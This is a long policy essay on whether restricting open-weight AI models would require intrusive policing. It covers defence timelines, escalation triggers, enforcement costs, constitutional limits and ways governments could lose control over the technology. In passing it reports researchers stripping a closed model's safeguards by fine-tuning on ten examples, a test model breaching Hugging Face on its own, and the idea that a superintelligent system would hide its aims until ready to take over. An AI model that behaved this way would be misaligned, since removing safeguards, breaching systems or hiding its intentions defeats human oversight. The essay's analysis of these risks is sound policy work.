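Lambert made this case in April in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He accused critics of open models of assuming that the gap between open and closed models would stay the same, and of treating a specific worry about hacking as a reason to restrict open models in general. Similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had faded, he wrote. He argued that judging the danger requires knowing whether open models are keeping up in hacking specifically, what tools a model needs around it, how much it costs to run, and how many flaws defenders can fix first.

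Lambert guessed that running a model on the scale of Mythos would take about 100 H100 chips and cost roughly $10,000 a day, which is too expensive for many of the people who could download it. But Kimi K3, which came out three months later, costs about a seventh as much to run, though it is worse at hacking than the best closed models. Lambert also asked about hacking, and AISI has since found in tests that the gap between open and closed models is not much wider there than in general ability.

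Lambert conceded that hacking might be a red line, beyond which publishing a model's weights becomes morally doubtful. His objection is therefore strongest against broad bans, and it gives little reason to think that access to a dangerous hacking model will stay limited to supervised users.

The line between supervised and unsupervised use is also less sharp than the premise implies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Some people also use supervised and unsupervised models at the same time. Anthropic banned a developer in China who had used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, but the developer was already running a separate model on an internal network, which the ban could not affect.

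### Whether defence can keep up

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander estimates that defenders have a head start of about six months, during which the companies with the best closed models can warn others, prepare and fix weaknesses. Lambert adds that organisations could adapt open-weight models to strengthen their own software, so a ban might weaken defenders too.

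Six months is long enough to find a great many flaws but may not be long enough for everyone to install the fixes. Attackers can also automate their response to defences. One espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Learning to recognise a malicious program used to gain defenders time, but it may gain them very little against a group like this.

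A large bank with a good security team may well keep up, but a small hospital that runs old software probably won't. Whether the harm stays tolerable depends heavily on the weaker organisations, and nobody has good figures for how well they will cope.

Defence looks harder in biology, because people cannot be updated against a new disease as software can against a new attack. Bostrom suggests other precautions, such as limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, watching for outbreaks and improving air filters. These measures could make an attack harder or limit its effects without anyone searching private computers, but he warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers.

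### Whether governments will tolerate the risk

Alexander agrees with Leicht that governments will act, but expects them to act late. He says the public often resists even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then demands drastic measures once it has happened, and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Covid pandemic and the breach of Hugging Face as examples. He doesn't think a government would do nothing while attackers wiped out whole towns every week.

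That last point is hard to dispute, but the premise has to hold before the attacks become that bad, and Bostrom gives a reason to doubt it. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a crisis or an accident could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Without unmistakable evidence, he writes, the will for strong preventive action "may never materialize". Governments have also lived with ransomware and large data thefts for years without policing everyone who owns hacking tools.

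The events of 2026 support the more cautious version of the premise. US officials acted quickly against two American companies, but did not restrict several strong open-weight models that appeared afterward. It is reasonable to expect harsh measures after a mass-casualty attack that investigators trace to a published model, but much less so in response to a forecast alone.

Alexander expects open-weight models to be banned in the long run, but he does not campaign for a ban. He is neutral about the models and wants to give their defenders a chance to prove him wrong. Open-weight models let people own their AI outright instead of depending on a company, and he thinks campaigning for an early ban would waste political support and fail anyway.

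### Whether only policing would work

The last premise is the strongest claim, since a single adequate alternative would refute it. A government could instead test models before release, control new chips, or protect the laboratories and networks that attackers would target. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building safeguards into chips, so that people could share weights widely while the hardware checked how the weights were used. It warns that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored services. The paper cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

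A defender of the premise can reply that each alternative leaves gaps. Testing fails if a foreign developer ignores it, and safeguards in new chips don't affect old ones. Users can also combine models. Pesce notes that the company OpenRouter reported better results from combining Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 than from Fable 5 alone, and suggests that models judged safe individually could reach a restricted level of ability together. That would push a government towards monitoring what people do with models.

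But policing has gaps as well. In 2026, Anthropic stopped several scientists whose research could have helped to develop biological weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* in The New York Times. The company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, even though it had records of how they used its models. Police who found only a file of weights on someone's computer would have far less evidence of how that person had used the model.

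The argument also depends on how reliable the policing has to be. Counterterrorism agencies prevent many attacks but not all. That record would not be nearly good enough if a single successful attack could kill billions, and the argument would then lead beyond counterterrorism to something like Bostrom's universal surveillance. Ordinary policing and better security may be enough if each successful attack costs a company some money. Enforcement on the scale of counterterrorism makes most sense for dangers in between, such as attacks that could each kill hundreds or thousands of people.

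The premise that models spread to unsupervised people has the best support of the five. The evidence that models help attackers is strong for cybercrime, but it does not yet extend to mass harm. Most people would accept that governments will react harshly to a catastrophe. The main disagreement is therefore about whether defence can keep up, and whether policing users is the only remaining option if it can't. Someone who expects patches, vaccines and controls on materials to work has little reason to expect house searches, even if they accept the other premises.

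### What might trigger escalation

A government that will escalate at some point still has to choose when. If it waits too long, people will have copies of the model, or an attack will already have happened. If it moves in a panic, it may take powers it does not need. Four events could plausibly prompt it to escalate.

| Trigger | Would it come early enough? | Would it invite overreaction? |
|---|---|---|
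| A test finds a dangerous capability | Yes, if the test is quick and comes before release | Less than the others, if the threshold is set in advance |
| An open-weight model matches a restricted one | Probably before most of the harm, but after people have copies | Somewhat, if officials rely on general scores |
| A mass-casualty attack | Too late for its victims, and for others unless attacks worsen gradually | Very likely |
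| An AI system causes harm on its own | Yes for small failures, perhaps not for a takeover | Likely, and the response might fall on the wrong people |

The most orderly trigger for restrictions is a test result showing what a model can do. Anthropic rejects a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) sorts possible US measures against dangerous open-weight models into four levels. Measures in the first three levels would apply only if the government had concluded, for example after standard tests, that the models posed an unacceptable risk.

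It is hard to choose a test that is both fast and realistic. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results almost six months later. By then, an open-weight model could have caught up with the models they tested. Written tests are faster, but the gap between Zhang's results and Hong's suggests that they may exaggerate the danger.

A threshold also has to correspond to a level of risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A doubling would be serious, but how much coercion it would justify depends on how likely such an outbreak was to begin with.

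It is easier to notice when an open-weight model matches a restricted one. The match shows that the restriction has stopped working, and officials may feel they have to respond. But by then, anyone who wants the weights can get them. Even the official tests of Kimi K3, published four days before its release, left almost no time to act. Officials might also mistake a match on general tests for a match in hacking or biology, which is the confusion Lambert warns about.

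Alexander expects the trigger for a ban to be a limited disaster, such as a series of costly hacks or a small biological attack. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax campaign would be enough to prompt a ban, long before anyone could use AI to kill millions.

The main weakness of this argument, which Alexander acknowledges, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may try one in the interval. If the interval lasted a year and attempts occurred independently, once every two years on average, the chance of no warning attack would be *e*^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI made attempts four times as frequent, the chance would fall to about 14%. Alexander expects more frequent attempts, and thinks that hacking alone would probably provide enough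 warning.

Bostrom suggests that if a technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to allow a billion deaths as a million. The first successful attack might therefore not be small. He also points out that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but there might be only days of warning.

A deadly attack would also be the most likely cause of overreaction. Bostrom expects that the loss of a few great cities would create strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a milder example, President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of the Act to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and Congress did not end that programme until 2015. Leicht cites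 the Act in arguing that some AI legislation should pass soon, because laws written during a crisis have often given the president more power.

An incident caused by an AI system itself would raise different problems. In July, a closed model that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face. Searching for downloaded weights would not have prevented this, though tighter rules for developers would be a sensible response. Small incidents like this give early warning, but Alexander doubts that a takeover by a superintelligent system would, because such a system would avoid alerting anyone until it was ready. He thinks governments can wait for a first disaster before acting to prevent criminal misuse, but not before acting to prevent a takeover.

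Bostrom considers a way to avoid choosing between acting too early and acting too late. A government could build a surveillance system in calm times, leave it mostly switched off, and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it. That might be safer than building one in a panic. But a later government would inherit the system, and Bostrom accepts that its existence could make oppression more likely even if its builders never meant to use it that way.

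## What enforcement costs

The enforcement cost of a restriction is everything people give up to make it effective. It has five parts: administration, lost use and investment, weaker defence, evasion, and lost liberty, including the danger that officials abuse their powers.

The best evidence comes from the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, which lasted less than three weeks and applied to one company. No government has enforced a possession ban on general-purpose models or policed their users like suspected terrorists, so the last two columns of the table are predictions.

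| Kind of cost | Requests, orders and licences | Penalties for possession or use | Counterterrorism-level enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Tests, paperwork and customer checks at companies | Police and courts that can identify a forbidden model | Permanent agencies, informants and operations abroad |
| Lost use and investment | Late releases and customers cut off | Hospitals, universities and hobbyists delete models they rely on | Companies avoid whole lines of work |
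| Weaker defence | Security teams lose the newest models for a time | Security teams lose models they run on their own machines | Researchers who study attacks risk arrest |
| Evasion | Customers switch to foreign or open-weight models | People trade copies on hidden sites | Police adopt more intrusive methods to follow them |
| Liberty and abuse | Officials can favour or punish a few companies | Officials can search homes and choose whom to prosecute | Officials can watch people who have done nothing wrong |

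### Administration

At the lower levels, companies do most of the paperwork. After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that Anthropic's customers might need their own compliance systems. Many companies have built a model into internal tools, or into software agents that send it requests automatically. If a foreign employee uses one of these tools, the company may make a "deemed" export without noticing. To prevent that, it would have to trace every route that prompts and code take to the model, and know the nationality of everyone with access.

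Developers would have the same problem with their own staff. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading American developers at up to 70%, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because some foreign-born engineers have become citizens. But the ban did cover some of Anthropic's founders, who are foreign nationals according to the technology analyst Evans (2026).

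Testing also takes a lot of labor. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release. An agency that wanted to license every leading model would need many skilled people, and they would still miss some problems.

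Costs would rise steeply once the rules applied to individuals. The model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. Many were probably automated or repeated, but if only one in a hundred came from a new person, the police would have 30,000 more people to consider each month for this model alone.

### Lost use and investment

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". All of them lost access on 12 June, and it was restored 19 days later. The size of the loss is harder to measure, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. They lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, which would be small for someone drafting emails and larger for someone who had rebuilt a product around Fable 5.

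Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that such interruptions threaten the whole industry's finances (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said developers spend enormous sums training a leading model and recover a significant fraction of the money in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay therefore shortens the most profitable period. Ball also argued that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI to nearly the whole world, and that they would not spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve the 100 or so companies that the government approves.

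Ball's employer, OpenAI, had a direct interest. The quotation appeared on 26 June, the day the company had planned to release GPT-5.6. *6/25*, in the newsletter mtslive, reported that officials had instead asked to approve each preview customer individually.

The first part of the argument still looks sound. Even a short order can take up a large part of the period in which a developer has little competition. If a leading model keeps its advantage for four months, the 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 used up about a tenth of that time. Anthropic lost a larger share, because Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of the 48 days between its release and the release of Kimi K3's weights. That is about two-fifths of the period, though Anthropic lost a smaller share of its earnings from the model because some customers stayed after Kimi K3 arrived.

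A rule that delayed every American developer equally would do less damage because none would fall behind another, though they would all lose ground to foreign developers and to open-weight models that people already had.

The second part is a prediction about lasting restrictions, and the June controls were too brief to test it. A lot of investment is at stake. Graylin and Rosenwasser expected the biggest cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. But they think betting so much on developers that lose money is a far greater danger to the American economy than any regulation would be. If they are right, some of the investment that restrictions put at risk was unsound anyway.

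### Weaker defence

Two days after the directive, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking the government to withdraw the directive. More than 40 people had signed by that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). By the next day over 100 had, including people from Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, Associated Press, 2026).

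The signatories accepted that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Many of them already used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits. They wanted programmers and security teams to have the best tools for fixing flaws in new software and decades of old code before an adversary found them. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers, unlike defenders, are not bound by policy.

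If other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little from the order, just as attackers do, since both can switch to GPT-5.5. The letter is more convincing about Mythos 5, because only trusted defenders had it. Shutting it off hurt them and probably stopped very few attackers.

Nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired because of the order. Scott Alexander estimates that defenders have a head start of about six months, so as a rough measure of the loss, a 19-day shutdown uses up about a tenth of that lead. Such delays worry the industry. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warned in another open letter that they had "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (quoted in Crellin (2026), *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

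A restriction can also help defenders if it gives them access while keeping attackers out. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and the list of approved organisations that Commerce issued on 26 June were both meant to do this. The difficulty is deciding who goes on the list, which Evans put at around 100 US companies and government agencies. A large bank might get a place, but a county hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of free software probably would not, even though they often need the most help.

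Penalties for possession would also affect security teams, which run open-weight models on their own machines partly because they do not want to send details of a client's unfixed security flaws to another company. A ban would have to exempt them, and officials would then have to decide who counts as a security researcher, when many good ones are students or amateurs.

### Evasion

The simplest way to escape a restriction is to change supplier, which is usually legal. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, with weights that any company could download and use, and advertised it as available regardless of borders. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, described Z.ai as filling the gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that, within about two weeks, Rio de Janeiro's city government had published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen,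 and the Japanese developer Sakana was promoting a model "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models to avoid depending on anyone else.

Allied leaders in Europe and Canada also worried that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects, Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* five days after the order.

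Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three model launches as responses to the directive. This is plausible for the advertising, but Z.ai, Rio and Sakana must have been working on the models themselves before 12 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so its customers are unusually ready to change supplier. More importantly, Graylin and Rosenwasser published on 1 July, so almost all of that rise must have come before the directive could have had much effect. Low prices probably explain much of it.

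The measured effect is that competitors used the order to sell their models and foreign leaders complained. Graylin and Rosenwasser forecast that the loss of trust will be hard to repair. This is reasonable, because a foreign company that has lost a model overnight has good reason to keep a second supplier, even if it goes back to the first.

Where the customers go affects safety. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. A customer who switches to GLM-5.2 on private machines avoids that check and Anthropic's other controls. Most of these customers are harmless, but some criminals will switch too, and they will be harder to catch.

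Policing may then expand to follow them. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander describes how this happened with drugs. He distinguishes a rule's direct harm from the indirect harms caused by enforcement and attempts to avoid it. The direct harm of banning cocaine is that people who enjoy it cannot get it. Indirectly, enforcement in the United States led to police raids without warning, searches of people on the street, and sniffer dogs at airports. Abroad, the illegal trade enriched Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries.

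Banned AI models would probably not create cartels, because people could copy them from each other for free. The profitable trade would be in scarce things, such as time on unregistered chips, stolen weights that few people have, or models skilfully adapted for attacks. But the police would face similar pressure. If they found people passing models around on hard drives, they would have to search more bags and homes or accept that the ban was failing.

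### The dispute over surveillance

Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI development together by tracking AI chips. Opponents had called it Orwellian. He replied that the United States already regulates controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult.

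He describes the burden as real but limited. A month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Doctors fill in extra forms, patients sometimes miss a prescription, and severe shortages occasionally occur, but few people would call the result a surveillance state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. He also thinks that, if American industries were ranked by how annoying their regulation is, the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th. This second guess is very rough. A chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th, and his own first estimate was from the 40th to the 75th.

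He adds that people already live with more monitoring than the plan would require. Banks watch ordinary payments. In January 2026 the Trump administration adopted rules that make chipmakers check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company's leaders decided not to. Plan A would forbid companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations with AI, so in that respect it would reduce monitoring.

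This is a strong answer to people who object to inspecting factories, but a weaker one to people who fear for private users, because the medicine rules go further than the comparison suggests. Medicine regulators also started with the supply chain, but the pharmacy database records what individual patients take, and having Xanax without a prescription is a crime in the United States.

Alexander's critics expect AI rules to reach private users in the same way. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, so hardly anyone has one at home, but some hobbyists buy old data-centre equipment once it becomes cheap. Any fixed limit on computing power would eventually cover their home machines. AI chips and graphics cards also do similar arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. If officials restricted one design, manufacturers would sell another that fell just outside the definition, and officials would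 then widen it.

Alexander has a good reply on training. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. The plan would restrict consumer hardware only if production were heading for roughly double its present level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s unless AI speeds up economic growth. Governments might then tax ordinary chips or have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI. Some critics regard such a redesign as exactly what they feared, because it would limit what people can do with their own computers.

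The reply does not cover running a model, which takes far fewer chips than training one. Inspecting factories and data centres could not stop people from running models they had already downloaded.

Alexander does not suggest that it could. Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search computers for old ones. He calls the ban a real loss of freedom. To compensate, the plan would require companies to publish their research so that others with enough chips could build comparable models, but he worries that a government might adopt the ban without that requirement.

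Some opponents of strict chip controls worry more about who would run the system than about home computers. They accept modest export controls and identity checks but argue that draconian measures can themselves make an irreversible catastrophe more likely. Officials who decided who in the world could use large amounts of computing power would have enormous power over everyone else. A leader might use that power to stay in office permanently, especially while democratic institutions are weakening. The resulting society could last indefinitely and involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

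They also reject the comparison with uranium. A government can control uranium without watching anyone who uses electricity from a nuclear plant. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody has found a technical way to detect the dangerous ones while keeping the rest private.

Alexander also worries about concentrated power, but he expects it to come from a lack of regulation. One company might win the race to build the strongest AI, take over much of the economy, and merge its interests with those of its government. Plan A is meant to leave 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries with roughly equal models. The risk of concentrated power depends largely on who holds the controls. Under Plan A, both the United States and China could halt work at a data centre, and each would be watching the other. That defence would not apply to a system that one president could run alone.

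### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment's protection of speech limits some of these costs in the United States. How much it limits them depends partly on whether a model's weights count as speech, which Vagle considers unclear.

The main precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s, export controls required Daniel Bernstein to get a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed with him that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fought those controls and sees the June directive as similar. EFF argues that people need access to such tools to express themselves, and that export controls are unusually easy to abuse. It accepts that real security risks may eventually justify limited rules.

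Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the case more narrowly, noting that the appeals court did not extend protection to object code, the form of a program that only machines read. A model's weights are more like object code, because engineers do not discuss ideas by reading out trillions of numbers. The algorithms that train a model probably are speech, because people write, read and teach them. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, which may incline them towards this reading. A researcher who publishes a modified model to demonstrate a finding could still argue that the weights are part of the demonstration, much as Snuffle was part of Bernstein's academic work.

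If weights are speech, a rule against publishing them without permission is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are most hostile to outright bans. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to allow it. As Mark and Scher read the case, the test is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government won a rare order in 1979, when a judge forbade the magazine *The Progressive* to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

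A licensing system is easier to defend. Mark and Scher call it an administrative prior restraint and list four procedural safeguards that courts require:

1. Officials must apply clear standards.
2. They must decide promptly.
3. The applicant must be able to go to court.
4. The government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

The American arrangements of 2026 would have trouble meeting the first of these, because the White House has not published its framework. They might also fail the fourth, because Commerce restricted Fable 5 without explaining its concern in the letter.

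Courts drop these requirements for rules that only govern the time, place and manner of speech. If the licensing tests are neutral about what a model may say, the government must show that they serve an important public interest. If they single out certain content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, it must show that they are narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think that a government could meet even this stricter standard in the case of biological weapons. They rely on the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on material support for terrorist groups, which did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

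Bans on possession may also conflict with the First Amendment. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films at home. In 1990 it allowed states to ban possession of child sexual abuse images, largely because of the harm to the children. A government would presumably argue that a dangerous model is more like the second case, or that it is not speech at all. Neither argument is certain to succeed for a general-purpose model that most people use for ordinary work.

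### Abuse of the powers

The risk that officials will abuse an enforcement power counts against it even if they never do. The size of that risk depends on how likely abuse is and how much harm it could do. The chance that abuse will happen at some point also grows the longer the power is kept. If the chance of serious abuse is 2% each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one serious abuse is about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 45% over thirty. At 5% a year, it is about 40% over ten years. Nobody knows the true figure, but a power that seems safe for one emergency may not be safe to keep.

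Some features of the American system probably raise the chance of abuse. When the government keeps its criteria secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was a mistake or a favour. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* accepts that private companies should not decide alone how to release a model like Mythos, but objects that the White House had no specific legal authority to block one and no clear threshold for doing so. Ball called the result "informal" and "highly improvised". Evans complained of officials "banning and unbanning products with no process or transparency".

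The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers. The agency has the expertise, but it also spies on foreign computer systems. A model that finds unknown flaws is therefore valuable to it, and it might prefer that others not use the model to fix them. There is no public evidence that the agency has acted on this interest, but classified tests would make it very hard to discover if it did.

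Officials could also use the powers to reward or punish companies, and EFF suspects they already have. According to EFF, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. The government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court temporarily blocked the designation, which EFF estimates would otherwise have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. EFF thinks the June export controls may have been another attempt to punish the company.

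The evidence on whether the June order was retaliation is mixed. Officials had a specific report from Amazon about Fable 5, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back its own model, which suggests that they were worried about the technology. But they sent Anthropic an order with threats of prosecution and OpenAI only a request. EFF itself leaves open that the order was simply a bad security measure. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in an October interview that export controls can keep AI developers in line, and he ruled out Anthropic's return to Pentagon work (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Such remarks give companies a reason to fear retaliation, though they don't prove it.

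At the higher levels of coercion, officials could use the same powers against individuals. If hundreds of thousands of people kept a copy of a banned model, prosecutors could charge only a few of them. They might choose the most dangerous, or a journalist or opposition activist who happened to have the file. The defendant would be guilty either way, so a court might find the abuse hard to correct.

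### Safeguards and their limits

The most common proposal is for Congress to write the rules. Anthropic, Conner and the Atlantic Council have all asked for this in some form, and Mark and Scher think courts would require it, because judges expect Congress to authorise such important new powers. The signatories of the June letter wanted officials to consult industry and academia and to make policy through a democratic process. They also asked for transparent enforcement that gives companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem (Defense One, 2026), whereas Anthropic had been given 90 minutes to comply.

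A statute would make favouritism easier to detect, since anyone could compare a decision with the published criteria. But legislatures can write bad laws, especially in the weeks after an attack. Mark and Scher warn that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI. Precise thresholds could be out of date within a year, but making them vague would leave the decision to officials.

Outside evaluators could check the government's claims about a model. In June, they might have compared Fable 5 with its competitors and told the public whether Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws. This would work best if officials had to publish a reason for overruling them. However, few people have the skills to evaluate models, and many of those who do have worked for the developers or hope to. Evaluators would also need secret information to assess the most serious dangers, and could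 not then tell the public everything they found.

Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power once the emergency has passed, but American experience with them is not encouraging. The section of the PATRIOT Act that the NSA later used to collect phone records was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, and most of the public did not learn about the collection until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. An expiry date is more useful if officials have to report publicly how they have used the power before legislators vote on renewing it.

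Judicial review is probably the most important safeguard, and it worked for Anthropic in the supply-chain case. It is less useful when a company cannot wait for a ruling. The June controls ended before any court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Secret courts are a weaker safeguard still. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side, began approving the phone-records programme in 2006. Nine years later, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it.

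Review also depends on someone being able to sue. A company knows when it has received an order, but people under secret surveillance usually do not know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

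## What losing government control means, and how it could happen

A government may stop enforcing a restriction because these burdens are too great, or it may keep enforcing it and still fail. Either way, it loses control over the technology. Several more things would have to go wrong before it also lost the capacity to govern and could no longer keep order, and some of them could go wrong even if the restriction held. Supporters of tough enforcement often assume that the first loss would lead to the second.

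### How governments could lose control over the technology

The most detailed account is Barnett's *The Closing Window*, which examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to see the risks as unacceptable. The answer depends on what restraint would involve, so Barnett assumes the regime proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, states would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made small training runs more powerful. They would also verify each other's compliance.

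People could keep using existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. The term covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. Even a model that was harmless in itself would count if it could speed up AI research enough, and experts might disagree for months about whether a new model had reached that point.

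Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each of the 15 would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot find existing chips, or cannot track new ones | None |
| Limits on training | None | Developers train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need far less training |
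| Dangerous models | None | None | A developer trains one; the weights get out; a model spreads on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | None |

Everything in the last column involves knowledge or files that people can copy. Political failures are mostly easier to reverse, since a president who refuses inspections can change course or lose an election. But they can still lead to failures that can't be reversed. In Barnett's chart of how the pathways interact, eight of the other 14 pathways can lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. If two rivals refused inspections for three years and then relented, one of them might have trained such a model in the meantime.

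Governments could also cause the loss of control themselves. Barnett suggests that a state expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some computing power unmonitored.

Ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Training leaves many copies behind, including saved intermediate versions. Even if the training logs were tamper-proof, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, and the developer could do this far more easily than an outsider. Someone might also have copied the model before surveillance began.

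Barnett also doubts that governments would recognise their last chance to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know before training a model what it will be able to do. There is no reliable test of whether a model could by itself set off dangerous progress in AI research. People may learn only afterwards that they have passed a point of no return, which is why Barnett wants governments to prepare early.

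The paper's ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. It gives no probabilities or dates, so governments cannot use it to work out whether they have two years or twenty. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to superintelligence development and also produced the draft treaty. The reasoning seems sound for published weights and better algorithms, which nobody can take back. It is less certain that chips will spread too widely to track, because a few large data centres still hold most of the computing power.

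The regime also sets a very high standard. Barnett accepts that governments willing to tolerate more risk, for example by relying on legal liability, have less need for such comprehensive monitoring. A government that can no longer secure a verified worldwide halt could therefore still keep a dangerous model out of most companies and off the main hosting sites.

### The monopoly on force

In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Murderers and gangs use force in every country without ending this monopoly, because few people think they have a right to and the police can usually arrest them. Security guards may use force only because the law allows it. A state loses its monopoly when it cannot stop a rival from punishing people, collecting payments and settling disputes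 in part of its territory.

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* during the English Civil War, argued that people accept a powerful state and obey it in exchange for protection from each other. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022) adds that the state benefits if its citizens keep the danger in mind, because they have less reason to obey once they feel safe. Officials who warn that AI threatens public order may be right, but they also gain power if people believe them.

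By Weber's standard, someone who secretly runs a forbidden model at home breaks the law but does not challenge the state, because they have not used force or claimed authority over anyone. The government can still collect taxes, enforce court judgments and arrest violent people. It would lose its capacity to govern if it could no longer do these things across much of the country.

### Between a weak state and an unrestrained one

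A state can also be too strong. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both powerful and roughly balanced. In their terms, an "absent Leviathan" is a state too weak to protect people, and a "despotic Leviathan" is one that society cannot restrain. Countries stay in the corridor between the two when citizens resist abuses of power but also demand that the state do its job.

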